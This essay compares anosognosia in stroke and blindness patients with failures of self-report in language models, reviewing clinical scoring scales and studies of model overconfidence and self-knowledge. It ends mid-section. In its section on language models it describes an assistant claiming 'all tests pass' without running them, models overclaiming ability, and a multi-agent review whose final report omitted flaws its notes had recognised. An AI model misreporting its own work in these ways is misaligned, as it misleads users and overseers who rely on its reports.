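# Anosognosia and unawareness of one's own deficits as a model for AI self-assessment failures

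## What anosognosia is and what it is compared with in language models

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit after brain injury or disease. Researchers have studied it most in hemiplegia, the paralysis of one side of the body that often follows a stroke. In a structured interview, an examiner asks a patient whose left arm is paralysed, "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?" (wording from *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*). Some patients admit that they have not, while others say that they have, although the arm has not moved.

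When a doctor asks some patients to lift both arms, they lift only the healthy one and insist that both went up. The neurologist Josef Gerstmann described this in 1942, and *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) quotes the passage at length. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes a 63-year-old man whose left side was completely paralysed five weeks after a brain haemorrhage. He complained of nothing and could not understand why nobody helped him get up to walk. When the doctor asked where his left hand was, he held out his right. When asked whether he could move the left one, he took hold of it with his right hand and shook it vigorously.

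### History

Seneca wrote of a woman who did not know she had gone blind and kept asking her keeper to take her out because the house was dark. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reprints the passage in Montaigne's version. The medical record starts much later, in 1885, when von Monakow briefly mentioned two patients unaware of their blindness. Pick noted unawareness of paralysis in 1898. In 1899 Gabriel Anton published the first detailed account of a patient, a woman of 56 who was completely blind and did not know it. Denial of blindness caused by damage to the visual areas of the brain is still called Anton's syndrome.

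The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". He had seen two stroke patients with left hemiplegia who did not seem to know of it. When he asked one of them what her problem was, she told him about her backache and phlebitis and explicitly denied the paralysis. Babinski stressed that this could happen in a person who was not otherwise confused. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, adds that Babinski saw that the term could cover unawareness of many other disabilities. Clinicians now use it for unawareness of memory loss, blindness and the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, among others.

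### Damage, frequency and course

Both of Babinski's patients had damage to the right side of the brain, which controls the left side of the body, and he asked whether anosognosia might be specific to damage there. The evidence so far suggests that it mostly is. In a 1978 study by Cutting, 28 of 48 patients with left hemiplegia denied their weakness, compared with 3 of 22 with right hemiplegia. In *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025) list the usual sites of damage as the posterior parietal cortex, the frontal cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain.

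A more direct test comes from epilepsy surgery. To find out which hemisphere carries language, doctors inject a barbiturate that briefly shuts down one hemisphere and movement on the opposite side of the body. Gilmore and colleagues asked eight patients about the weakness this had caused. All eight recalled it after the left hemisphere was shut down, but none did after the right was. Later studies found much smaller gaps between the hemispheres. In one, patients were unaware of the weakness after 94% of right-sided injections and 86% of left-sided ones.

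Part of the asymmetry between hemispheres may be an artefact of interviewing. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs language, and patients who cannot answer questions are not counted. Cocchini and colleagues, whose work Simioni and colleagues review, tested 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage in two ways. Using a spoken interview, they had to exclude 22 patients and found anosognosia in 10% of the rest. Using drawings of everyday actions, they excluded only 12 and found it in 40% of the rest.

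Estimates of how common anosognosia for hemiplegia is vary with the method of assessment. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, give a range of 15% to 54.1% after right-hemisphere damage. The rate depends heavily on whether a study counts patients who do not mention their paralysis but admit it as soon as someone asks about the arm. Studies that do not count these patients as anosognosic report lower rates, from about 10% to 32%.

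Most patients recover awareness. Beccherle and colleagues say the condition tends to fade or disappear within a few weeks of the injury. An older study by Hier and colleagues, which followed 41 stroke patients, found a median recovery time of 11 weeks, though this figure is approximate because patients were re-examined only every two to four weeks. Awareness can also return briefly. Holé and colleagues ran cold water into the left ear of three unaware patients, including the man who shook his own hand, and immediately afterwards all three fully acknowledged their deficits. The effect lasts about 15 minutes. This is weak evidence, since the study had only three patients and no placebo condition, but earlier groups had reported the same effect. It suggests that the brain damage had not destroyed whatever these patients needed to recognize their deficits.

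Even without cold water, patients' answers change. A patient may answer appropriately and deny any problem moments later. Another may admit that the left hand is hard to move, then say that daily life poses no difficulty. Some know about the leg but not the arm. The reverse is rarer, but in 1937 Von Hagen and Ives described a 76-year-old woman who knew that her memory was failing and her left arm was paralysed but denied that anything was wrong with her left leg. A general inability to think about oneself cannot explain such a case.

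### When awareness arrives

Clinicians classify patients by when they become aware of a deficit. A person with *anticipatory awareness* knows before trying that the action is impossible. A person with only *emergent awareness* discovers the difficulty when she tries. For example, she may say she can clap, then notice the problem when one hand doesn't move. *Intellectual awareness* is general knowledge of having had a stroke and of the deficits that may come with it. Patients with only this kind of awareness can explain why they are in hospital, but after failing to lift an arm in front of the doctor, they still say they can lift it.

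The same split occurs after other injuries. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, reports that people with traumatic brain injury often keep their intellectual awareness fairly well while their emergent and anticipatory awareness is impaired. Asking only whether a patient knows about a deficit is therefore too coarse. A prediction made before a task, a judgment made just after it and a general statement about one's health can each show a different level of awareness in the same person on the same day.

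### Indifference, neglect and lying

Babinski also saw patients who knew about their paralysis but did not seem to mind. He called this anosodiaphoria, or indifference to illness. Holé and colleagues describe a 69-year-old woman in Lyon who said nothing about her paralysed arm until the doctor pressed her, and then remarked that it did not move well, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". Writers disagree on how to classify such patients. Simioni and colleagues treat anosodiaphoria as the mild end of anosognosia, whereas McGlynn and Schacter insist that a flat emotional response does not imply ignorance. The second usage is more helpful here because it distinguishes unawareness from indifference.

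Neglect is a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left after right-sided brain damage. It tends to occur together with anosognosia and may contribute to it in some patients, because a person who never attends to the left arm has little chance of finding out that it is paralysed. But neglect cannot fully explain anosognosia. Bisiach and colleagues, who examined 97 patients with right-hemisphere damage in 1986, found 32 with moderate or severe anosognosia and little or no neglect, and four with marked neglect who knew about their paralysis.

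These patients are also not lying in the ordinary sense, which would mean knowing the truth and wanting somebody else to believe otherwise. The man who wondered why nobody helped him walk was acting on his belief as well as stating it, and McGlynn and Schacter point out that unaware patients may insist on returning to work they can no longer do. Neurologists use the word confabulation for a false statement made without intent to deceive, often to fill a gap in knowledge. Motivated denial, in which the patient registers the deficit at some level but cannot face it, is harder to rule out, and Babinski had already raised the possibility. McGlynn and Schacter define denial and unawareness separately, but they concede that nobody in the research on hemiplegia had tried to develop an objective way of telling them apart. Some patients who deny their paralysis also behave as if they knew about it,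 which makes the distinction harder to draw.

### Language models and what they report about themselves

A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, it computes how likely each possible next token is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After this training alone, a model can continue documents but is poor at conversation. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on examples of good answers and reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Post-training shapes how the model answers and acts, including how it describes itself.

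Many models also use tools. The model outputs a command in a fixed format, and a surrounding program carries it out, for instance by searching the web or running code. The program then adds the result to the text the model continues from.

When a user asks a model whether it can do a task or whether it ran the tests, the model generates its answer token by token, as it does all its text. The answer may well be accurate, because the preceding text often includes a record of tool use, post-training may have taught the model true things about its abilities, and its internal activations may carry information about its own state. But nothing guarantees that the answer will reflect any of this information, and the model can write "I ran the tests" whether or not it ran them. A model's self-report, like a stroke patient's, is therefore evidence to check against behaviour.

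Three failures of self-report in models invite comparison with anosognosia:

- **Overclaiming** is stating an ability, or a chance of success, higher than performance shows. Imagine a model that gives itself a 90% chance on each of a hundred programming problems and solves fifty.
- **Misreporting limits** is giving a wrong account of the conditions that restrict one's own working. Developers often compress a model by *quantization*, which stores its learned numbers at lower precision, say 4 bits each instead of 16, and which can degrade its output. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked compressed models whether they were quantized, and the models could not reliably tell.
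- **Fabricated action** is reporting a step that never took place. Imagine a coding assistant that writes "all tests pass" when the log contains no test run.

A model that reports an action it never took most closely resembles the patient who says he has touched the examiner's hand. A model that overclaims its abilities is more like the patient lying in bed and expecting to manage the stairs.

In October 2026, Izawa and colleagues explicitly drew the comparison with anosognosia. They used four openly available models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers), and treated quantization, which stores those numbers at lower precision, as a stand-in for brain damage. This gives researchers an intact original for comparison, which they have for a stroke patient but usually lack for a model. The weakness is that precision describes how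 the model is stored, whereas a patient with anosognosia is wrong about what he can do. A model could be unable to identify its precision and still judge its abilities accurately.

The psychiatrist Fukui (May 2026) considered the same term, anosognosia, in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* and rejected it. Fukui studied ten model configurations reviewing long documents divided among several copies of a model. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, the copies' private notes described how one-sided a contract was, yet the final report flagged none of the contradictions planted in it. Because the notes showed recognition, Fukui chose "anosodiaphoria" instead, to describe the behaviour without making claims about mechanism or feeling. The distinction is a good one, but the fit is loose, because a patient with anosodiaphoria is indifferent to her own paralysis, whereas the model failed to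 report flaws in a contract.

### From failure to report

Splitting self-assessment into steps helps show where it breaks down in both comparisons. The running examples are a paralysed arm and a failed software test.

1. **Evidence of failure.** Something has to signal that the action did not succeed. For the patient this is the sight and feel of an arm that has not moved; for the model it is an error message in its text.
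2. **Check against intention.** The evidence means nothing until it meets a record of what was supposed to happen. Theorists of movement call the process that makes this match a *comparator*: it sets the predicted result of an action against the result that the senses report. Hulbig cites one influential model that locates anosognosia here.
3. **Revision of belief.** One failed attempt has to count against the belief "I can lift this arm". A person can notice the failure and blame tiredness.
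4. **Stored self-model.** The revised belief has to last, by entering the person's standing picture of what he or she can do. Otherwise the next question gets the old answer.
5. **Report.** What the person or model represents has to reach what it says.

These steps are probably not so separate in real brains. Beccherle and colleagues describe broad agreement that anosognosia comes from damage to a whole network, with symptoms that partly depend on where the damage is. But the steps still help explain some cases. If a patient denies any weakness, tries to touch the examiner's hand, and admits that he did not reach it, then he received the evidence and the check worked, so the failure must be at a later step. If he says that he did reach it, the failure could be at any of the five steps.

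## How unawareness of a deficit is scored in patients and in models

Clinicians measure awareness either by interviewing patients or by comparing how patients judge their own abilities with how someone else judges them. The same patient can score as aware on one scale and unaware on another. Researchers who study language models compare a model's predicted success with its actual success. This resembles the clinical comparison, but it also lets them measure something the clinical totals leave out.

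### Interviews

Bisiach and colleagues published one of the most widely used interviews in 1986. The examiner first asks a general question about what is troubling the patient. If the patient mentions his paralysis in reply, he scores 0. He scores 1 if he mentions it only when asked about the strength of his limbs, 2 if he admits it only after the examiner has demonstrated it with routine neurological tests, and 3 if he never admits it.

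Strictly speaking, this scale measures how much prompting a patient needs. Beccherle and colleagues point out that a fully aware patient may not mention his paralysis at first because something else, such as pain, bothers him more. Other patients admit that the arm moves badly but blame joint disease or an old operation. Some researchers give these patients an intermediate score of 1.5, but studies use different cutoffs for anosognosia. Moro, Besharati and colleagues (2021), in *The Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA)*, counted patients who scored 1.5 or more as anosognosic, whereas *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* required a score of at least 2.

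Berti and colleagues added a confrontation task ten years after Bisiach's work. The examiner asks the patient where he is, why he is in hospital, how his left arm is and whether he can move it. If he denies any weakness, she asks him to touch her hand with his left hand, then asks whether he did. A patient who acknowledges the paralysis scores 0. One who denies it but admits he did not reach her hand scores 1, and one who says he did reach it scores 2.

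The Berti interview is more useful than Bisiach's scale for locating the error. Both patients who deny their paralysis would score 3 on Bisiach's scale, but they get different scores on Berti's. A Berti score of 1 implies that the patient received the evidence and compared it with what he was trying to do, so the error came afterwards, when the failed attempt should have changed his belief about the arm.

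Feinberg and colleagues (2000) used ten questions about movement and feeling in the paralysed arm, one of which quotes the doctors' opinion. The examiner scores each answer 0 for awareness, 0.5 for partial awareness and 1 for complete unawareness or denial, for a total between 0 and 10. This distinguishes degrees of unawareness that a four-point scale misses, though the examiner still has to decide what counts as partial awareness.

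### Comparing the patient with a caregiver

*Vata-m* (Della Sala, Cocchini and colleagues, 2009) introduced the Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment, or VATA-M. The patient looks at drawings of twelve everyday actions. Eight need both hands, such as opening a bottle, and four need both feet, such as climbing stairs. He rates his difficulty with each from 0 (no problem) to 3 (major difficulty or impossible). He can answer without speaking by pointing to a scale with a smiling face at one end and an unsmiling one at the other. A caregiver who sees him regularly rates him on the same actions. The *discrepancy score* is the caregiver's total minus the patient's.

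Suppose a patient's ratings add up to 6 and his wife's to 20. The discrepancy is 20 − 6 = 14, out of a possible 36. A negative score would mean that he rated himself worse than she did. In the original study, four patients underrated themselves badly enough for the authors to call it pathological.

Whether 14 is large depends on how much two people would disagree about a patient anyway. In Della Sala and colleagues' sample, two caregivers had independently rated each of 36 patients. The caregivers' totals differed by 1.9 points on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.2. The researchers set the threshold for anosognosia two standard deviations above the average, at 1.9 + 2 × 2.2 = 6.3. Scores above 6.3 and up to 12 indicate mild anosognosia, 12.1 to 24 moderate, and above 24 severe, so the husband's 14 is moderate.

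Only the threshold of 6.3 comes from data. The boundaries at 12 and 24 correspond to average gaps of one and two points per question. They are convenient places to divide the scale but aren't evidence that patients fall into three groups. The arm and leg questions also have their own bands, so a discrepancy of 10 is mild on the whole test but moderate on the arm scale if all of it comes from the eight arm questions.

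Four extra questions act as controls. A patient who expects no difficulty jumping over a lorry, or great difficulty drinking from a glass, has probably misunderstood the task or is repeating the same answer. Della Sala and colleagues excluded the 5 of their 68 patients who got any of these questions wrong.

Of the 63 who remained, 26 (41%) scored above the threshold, with similar rates among patients with left-sided brain damage (12 of 30) and right-sided damage (14 of 33). This is surprising, because anosognosia was strongly associated with the right hemisphere in the older interviews. But Della Sala and colleagues measured something slightly different. They included patients with mild weakness as well as complete paralysis, and tested them on average two to three months after the injury, when many patients have recovered awareness of a paralysis. The patients who scored as unaware also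 had milder weakness than the others, scoring 43 against 30 on a strength index where 100 is normal. Underestimating how hard it is to deal cards with a weak hand is a much less strange error than believing that a paralysed arm has just moved, so I would not compare the 41% with rates from studies of complete hemiplegia.

Questions about specific activities seem to detect unawareness well. Opening a bottle, washing dishes and dealing cards were the most sensitive of the arm questions. Questions about clapping and walking, which examiners often ask in interviews, were relatively poor. Scoring each limb separately was also informative, because fourteen patients were unaware of the problem in only one limb, and nine of them were equally weak in both.

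Clinicians use the same subtraction in dementia. *Resting-state networks and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* describes a 30-item questionnaire that patient and caregiver fill in separately. *Additive effect of patient anosognosia and theory of mind deficit* (2026) uses another 30-item questionnaire, on which both rate how easily the patient manages various tasks.

### The forty-item battery

Moro and colleagues designed the MUNA as a single assessment of the different ways awareness can fail. It has 40 items, and the examiner scores nearly all of them 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means clear unawareness or a clear abnormal feeling. They gave it to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and analysed the results of 100, of whom 48 were anosognosic according to the Bisiach or Berti interview and 52 were not.

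They then looked for groups of items on which patients' answers rose and fell together, and found five:

- explicit awareness, or what patients say about their movement and daily activities
- implicit awareness, which the examiner judges from how they lift a tray, open a book or put on a glove
- an impaired sense that the limb is their own
- an impaired sense of controlling it, including illusions of movement
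- emotional reactions to the paralysis.

To find out which of these groups of items separate anosognosic patients from aware ones, Moro and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is also used in the work on models. The curve plots the share of anosognosic patients who score above a cut-off against the share of aware patients who do, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anosognosic patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen aware one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

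Explicit awareness reached 0.96 and implicit awareness 0.78. The other three groups of items were below 0.54, which is close to useless. For example, 42% of the anosognosic patients had a disturbed sense of owning the limb, but so did 38% of the aware patients. Strange feelings about a paralysed arm are evidently common after a right-hemisphere stroke, whether or not the patient knows about the paralysis.

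The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because Moro and colleagues used the older interviews to decide who was anosognosic, and the explicit items resemble the questions in those interviews. The scores were therefore bound to agree fairly well. The MUNA also identified 15 patients whom the interviews had classed as aware, 11 of them on implicit awareness alone. Moro and colleagues take this as a sign that it is more sensitive, and they may be right. But the cut-off for implicit awareness is 0.75 points, and a patient scores a full point for doing one of the three tasks with one hand and some hesitation. Some of the 11 may have hesitated only because they were unsure how to pick up a tray.

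### Overconfidence and discrimination in models

A model needs no caregiver, because researchers can give it the tasks and count how many it solves. They ask it beforehand for its chance of success on each one. The counterpart of the discrepancy score is then

overconfidence = average predicted success − actual success rate.

However, average confidence can hide whether a model is more confident on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. Two models might each attempt ten programming tasks, solve five, and average 80% confidence. Model A gives itself an 80% chance on every task, while Model B gives itself 95% on the five it solves and 65% on the five it fails.

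| | Prediction on solved tasks | Prediction on failed tasks | Average prediction | Success rate | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 1.0 |

The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one. It measures *discrimination*, the ability to tell tasks the model will solve from tasks it will fail. *Calibration* is the match between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. The two models are equally badly calibrated on average.

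In practice they are very different. A user who learns that Model B fails the tasks it rates at 65% can give those tasks to somebody else. With Model A, the best she can do is subtract 30 points from every prediction, which gives 50% for every task. The corrected predictions are perfectly calibrated on average but don't help her decide which tasks to hand over.

The VATA-M total also doesn't show whether a patient knows which actions he finds difficult. One patient could reach a total of 6 by rating jumping and cycling as impossible and everything else as easy, and another by rating two actions that he manages well as impossible and everything else as easy. If their caregivers' totals are both 20, both patients score 14, though the first has a rough idea of where his difficulties lie and the second has none. A clinician can still compare the ratings action by action.

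In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both quantities in models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Experiment 1 used 1,140 short Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the probability that it would solve it correctly in a single attempt. The instructions warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the model write the code and checked whether it worked.

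Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still discriminated better than chance, though far from perfectly, so they were closer to Model B than to Model A. Across the Llama and GPT families, Barkan and colleagues found no trend for more capable models to assess themselves more accurately. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination appeared to improve, but most of these models still discriminated less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

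The newest models in the experiment were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe models as of late 2025. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning, the text that many models generate for themselves before they answer, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem there before predicting whether it would succeed. When they later used longer tasks that allowed reasoning, the reasoning models were no better at predicting their success.

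In this case, the percentage a model writes down is probably related to how it acts. When Barkan and colleagues let the models accept or decline paid tasks, the decisions largely followed the stated probabilities.

Overconfidence alone is not a sign of damage. Healthy people also overestimate themselves on hard tasks, and Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models distinguished questions they would get right from those they would get wrong about as well as people did, or better. The VATA-M threshold is meant to separate ordinary disagreement from pathology. Barkan and colleagues had no human results on their programming tasks from which to set a comparable threshold for models, and it isn't obvious where it should be, so a label like "moderately anosognosic" has no meaning yet for a model.

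### Does a model know anything special about itself?

A model may predict its failures correctly without any knowledge specific to itself. For example, it may predict that it will get an organic chemistry question wrong only because it learnt from its training text that such questions are hard. Another model could make the same prediction from the same question. To show that a model has self-knowledge, researchers need to find that it predicts its own behaviour better than an equally well-informed outsider could. In anosognosia, by contrast, an outsider judges the deficit better than the patient does.

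Patients can understand a task and still misjudge their own ability to do it. In the errand choice test, which Beccherle and colleagues describe, the examiner shows pairs of everyday actions, one needing a single hand (combing your hair) and the other needing both (folding a sheet of paper in half). Patients judged the complexity of the actions as accurately as healthy people did, but 31% of the 73 patients gave distorted answers when they had to choose which action would be easier for them in their present condition. Some patients did well on this test and badly on the VATA-M, or the reverse, so the two tests are not interchangeable, even though both measure what patients think they can do.

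*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 17 models for self-knowledge by observing their choices instead of asking them to rate themselves. The method comes from research on animals, which can decline a difficult trial but can't report how confident they are. In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions each, and the model learns how often the teammate was right. For each new question, the model then chooses whether to answer it or hand it to the teammate. If the model hands over the questions it would have got wrong, it must be using some signal of its own uncertainty or of the question's difficulty.

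Ackerman tried to separate these by measuring how well a model's choices tracked its own earlier performance after controlling for the questions' apparent difficulty. The strongest remaining correlations were only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They varied between sets of questions, and the models relied heavily on surface cues to difficulty. More recent models did better. Some models were also reluctant to delegate, which Ackerman attributes to post-training. Such a model would look overconfident in this game even if it had a good signal that it failed to use.

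The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. Ackerman asked a model a question it had answered before, told it that its previous answer was wrong, and asked for a different one, without showing it what it had said. To avoid repeating itself, the model had to work out what it would have answered. Since a model may also change its answer for no good reason, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told its previous answer had been lost, and checked whether random choice or added noise could explain the changes. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed on both sets of questions. These three are not the most recent models tested, and all come from OpenAI, so something in how OpenAI trains its models may matter more than general ability.

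I think this is better evidence of self-knowledge than a stated percentage, though still modest. Ackerman acknowledges that the models may have picked up facts about their own abilities during post-training, and that no design removes every clue in the questions.

### How the scores can mislead

A discrepancy score depends on the accuracy of the outside rating. Relatives may be distressed, or may not know what the patient can currently do. *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT* describes a related test for patients who have trouble using everyday tools. Because of these problems with relatives' ratings, the experimenter supplied the rating after testing the patient. Della Sala and colleagues defend their caregivers' ratings because relatives and professionals gave similar ones, and because the ratings correlated with a physiotherapist's measurements of strength.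 But the correlation was −0.47, which accounts for only about 22% of the variation. Some of the rest must arise because washing dishes takes more than strength, but some could be error. Automatic tests of computer code avoid this problem if the tests are correct.

Patients also learn the expected answers. After several doctors have asked a man why he is in hospital, he may say "a stroke" and mention his left arm while believing just as firmly that he can use it. Moro and colleagues therefore excluded the first two questions of the MUNA from the score. The problem is worse with a model, because its training text contains many descriptions of what AI systems can and cannot do. It can produce a plausible account of its weaknesses from that material alone, which is a good reason to use Ackerman's games or a comparison with measured performance instead of an interview.

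The method also determines who can take part. *Anosognosia for Motor Impairment Following Left Brain Damage* (Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues, 2009) reports unawareness in 10% of left-hemisphere patients assessed by spoken interview (two people) and 40% of those assessed with the VATA-M, which uses drawings (12 of 30). The drawings let more patients take part, but they may not explain the whole difference. The VATA-M also replaces general questions with specific ones about two-handed and two-footed actions, which may have detected unawareness that an interview would have missed. Della Sala and colleagues note that other studies have found more unawareness when patients rate specific tasks.

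Models are also sensitive to wording. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in 2024, on multiple-choice science questions. In one condition, they asked for an answer and a confidence rating together. In another, they showed a model ten questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly, then collected the answers separately. They measured the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

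On expert-level physics, Llama-3-70B's error fell from 47 percentage points to 17 when it did not have to answer at the same time, although its accuracy stayed at about 35%. On high-school biology, where it answered about 90% of questions correctly, the error rose from 2 points to 10. Most likely, the second method lowered the model's estimates in general, which reduced the error where they had been much too high and increased it where they had been about right. Someone who tested only the hard questions would conclude that the model had become more self-aware.

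Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman. Stated confidence rose for the expert and fell for the layman, while accuracy stayed much the same. A patient's answers may also change with the question, but a question about clapping and one about general health are about different things. Telling a model to play a layman changes neither its task nor its measured ability, so any change in its confidence has to come from the role.

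## Denying blindness, and describing images that were never supplied

Some blind patients confidently describe a doctor's tie when he asks about it, and many models confidently describe a photograph that a user asked about but never attached. Both questions presuppose something false, in the first case that the patient can see the tie and in the second that the user attached the photograph.

### Blindness with healthy eyes

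The retina sends signals along the optic nerves to a relay deep in the brain, which passes them to the primary visual cortex, in the occipital lobes at the back of the head. The visual cortex in each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so damage on one side leaves a person blind in half the field. Damage on both sides can cause *cortical blindness*, in which a person is completely blind although nothing is wrong with her eyes.

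The patient's pupils still narrow in bright light, because the nerve fibres that control them branch off before the signals reach the cortex. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* (Yew, Abdul halim and colleagues, 2014) lists the other signs: the back of the eye looks normal and the eyes move normally, but the patient does not blink when something approaches her face. Doctors can also place electrodes over the visual cortex and record its response to what they show her.

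*Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić, Sinanović and colleagues, 2014) describes a 76-year-old man who went blind in two stages. A stroke on the right took the left half of his visual field, and soon afterwards a stroke on the left took the rest. The staff found out he was blind when he asked them to open a door that was already wide open. He insisted that he could see, but he pointed in the wrong direction when they asked where the door was, and electrodes picked up no response from either eye.

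Anton's syndrome is rare even among people with cortical blindness. A 2024 review covered 72 cases, but the true number must be higher, since doctors do not write up every patient and some patients deny their blindness for only a few days.

### Two patients who said they could see

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman with mild dementia who had collapsed at home. When she reached the stroke unit, she was fully alert and had normal strength and feeling in all four limbs. She kept walking into objects, but said she could see the things around her. Her pupils reacted to light and her eyes looked healthy, but a brain scan showed fresh damage to the right occipital lobe and to the left occipital and parietal lobes.

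When asked about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. At meals she felt for the cutlery on her tray and accepted help with eating, while still denying that her sight was poor. She had some trouble understanding speech at first, so a few early answers may have been misunderstandings, but she continued to deny her poor sight after that trouble cleared up early in her stay.

Towards the end of her stay, she asked a nurse to light some candles because the room felt dark. Maddula and colleagues take this as a sign that she had regained some perception of light, which seems reasonable. Her request also resembles the complaint of Seneca's blind woman, who thought the house was dark. Both women had noticed that something was wrong and blamed the lighting.

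*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes the second patient, a 61-year-old man with three earlier brain haemorrhages. He came to hospital with a headache and vomiting. He could not identify objects by sight but recognized them as soon as he touched them, so he still knew what they were. He did not blink at threatening movements on either side, though his pupils reacted normally. A scan showed a large new haemorrhage at the back of the right hemisphere and old damage at the back of the left.

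He got worse the next day and needed surgery. On the fifth day he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and follow simple commands. He also said he could see, although he did not look towards the examiner and still did not blink at threats. When the examiner showed him a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. He also misnamed a watch, and when the staff corrected him, he insisted he had named it correctly.

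The white coat may have been a guess, and a sensible one in a hospital. Ferreira and colleagues also concede that they cannot rule out delirium, since they had no structured screening for it, and a confused patient might misname things for other reasons. The patient's answers about place and date make it less likely that general confusion was the full explanation. About a month after admission he acknowledged that his vision was reduced, but by then he could identify objects held close to his face. Because his awareness and sight improved over the same weeks, we cannot tell from this case whether one could have returned without the other.

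Yew and colleagues describe a more informative case on this point, a 57-year-old man who said he could see the floor but was unsure of its colour. He said he needed support to walk because of general weakness. A week later he no longer denied his blindness, though he could still see nothing finer than a moving hand.

### Why a blind person might claim to see

Anton thought that the damage had cut the visual areas off from working parts of the brain, such as those that produce speech. Without visual input, the speech areas would still produce an answer. On this account, the woman gave a wrong answer about the tie because her speech areas had no information about it and no signal that the information was missing.

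The scans weakly support this idea. Zukić and colleagues argue that the usual cause is probably damage to the parietal white matter, the fibres that connect one area to another. Both the 83-year-old woman and the 61-year-old man had damage reaching into a parietal lobe, but large strokes at the back of the brain often reach that far.

The history of Yew's patient is better evidence that blindness alone is not enough to cause denial. Five years earlier, he had also had strokes in both occipital lobes. He could then tell only light from dark, which is worse than seeing a hand move, but he showed no sign of denying it. The later strokes must have affected something else. They may have broken a connection to the speech areas or damaged a "monitor" that assesses incoming visual signals, a possibility Maddula and colleagues mention. His rapid recovery counts somewhat against a severed connection,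 which would be unlikely to heal in a week, though swelling around a stroke can subside in that time.

Anton's idea also doesn't easily explain how patients behave. If only speech were cut off, a patient should act like somebody who knows she is blind. The woman who felt for her cutlery did, but she also walked into things, and she would presumably have moved more carefully if she had known she was blind.

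A different explanation is that patients mistake mental images for sight. In *Imagery without perception* (1995), Goldenberg and colleagues studied a woman who was completely cortically blind and denied it. They could often trace the things she claimed to see to something she had just heard or touched, which she had apparently turned into a mental picture. She also correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects, so her visual imagination still worked. In *Facial blindsight* (2015), Solcà, Guggisberg and colleagues describe a similar case, a 67-year-old man who denied being blind. He described a person he could only hear as wearing red clothes and a green hat.

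This account holds only if visual imagination can survive the destruction of the primary visual cortex. Goldenberg's patient had lost nearly all of her primary visual cortex, but small islands of it remained, and Goldenberg and colleagues thought these might be necessary for visual imagery. *Cortical blindness and visual imagery* (1995) describes three cortically blind patients who provided strong evidence that the primary visual cortex is not essential for recalling images from memory.

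Mental images alone do not produce denial, however. Sighted people imagine things without thinking they see them. Some people who lose their sight develop Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which they have elaborate hallucinations of figures or buildings but know these are not real. So in Anton's syndrome the patient must also have lost the ability to tell an image from a perception. Goldenberg and colleagues suggested only as a possibility that patients confuse the two, and tracing a patient's claims to sounds and touches does not explain how the confusion arises.

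A patient may also have some vision left that he cannot report. Solcà and colleagues showed their patient pictures and made him choose between categories. He did no better than chance with shapes and objects, but he correctly told real faces from jumbled ones 82% of the time and his own therapists from strangers 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When shown a photograph of his wife, he said it was his best friend, a man who visited every day. Solcà and colleagues think a feeling of familiarity led to this answer. Such a feeling might also make it easier to believe that one can see, but it cannot explain the green hat.

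These explanations can be combined. Speech areas that receive no visual input could draw on imagery instead, and a faint signal from a face could make the resulting description more convincing. None of them fully explains why the patient still believes he can see after being told that he has misnamed a watch. To explain this, Ferreira and colleagues use a theory in which patients fail to update their beliefs about their own sight.

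### When the image is missing

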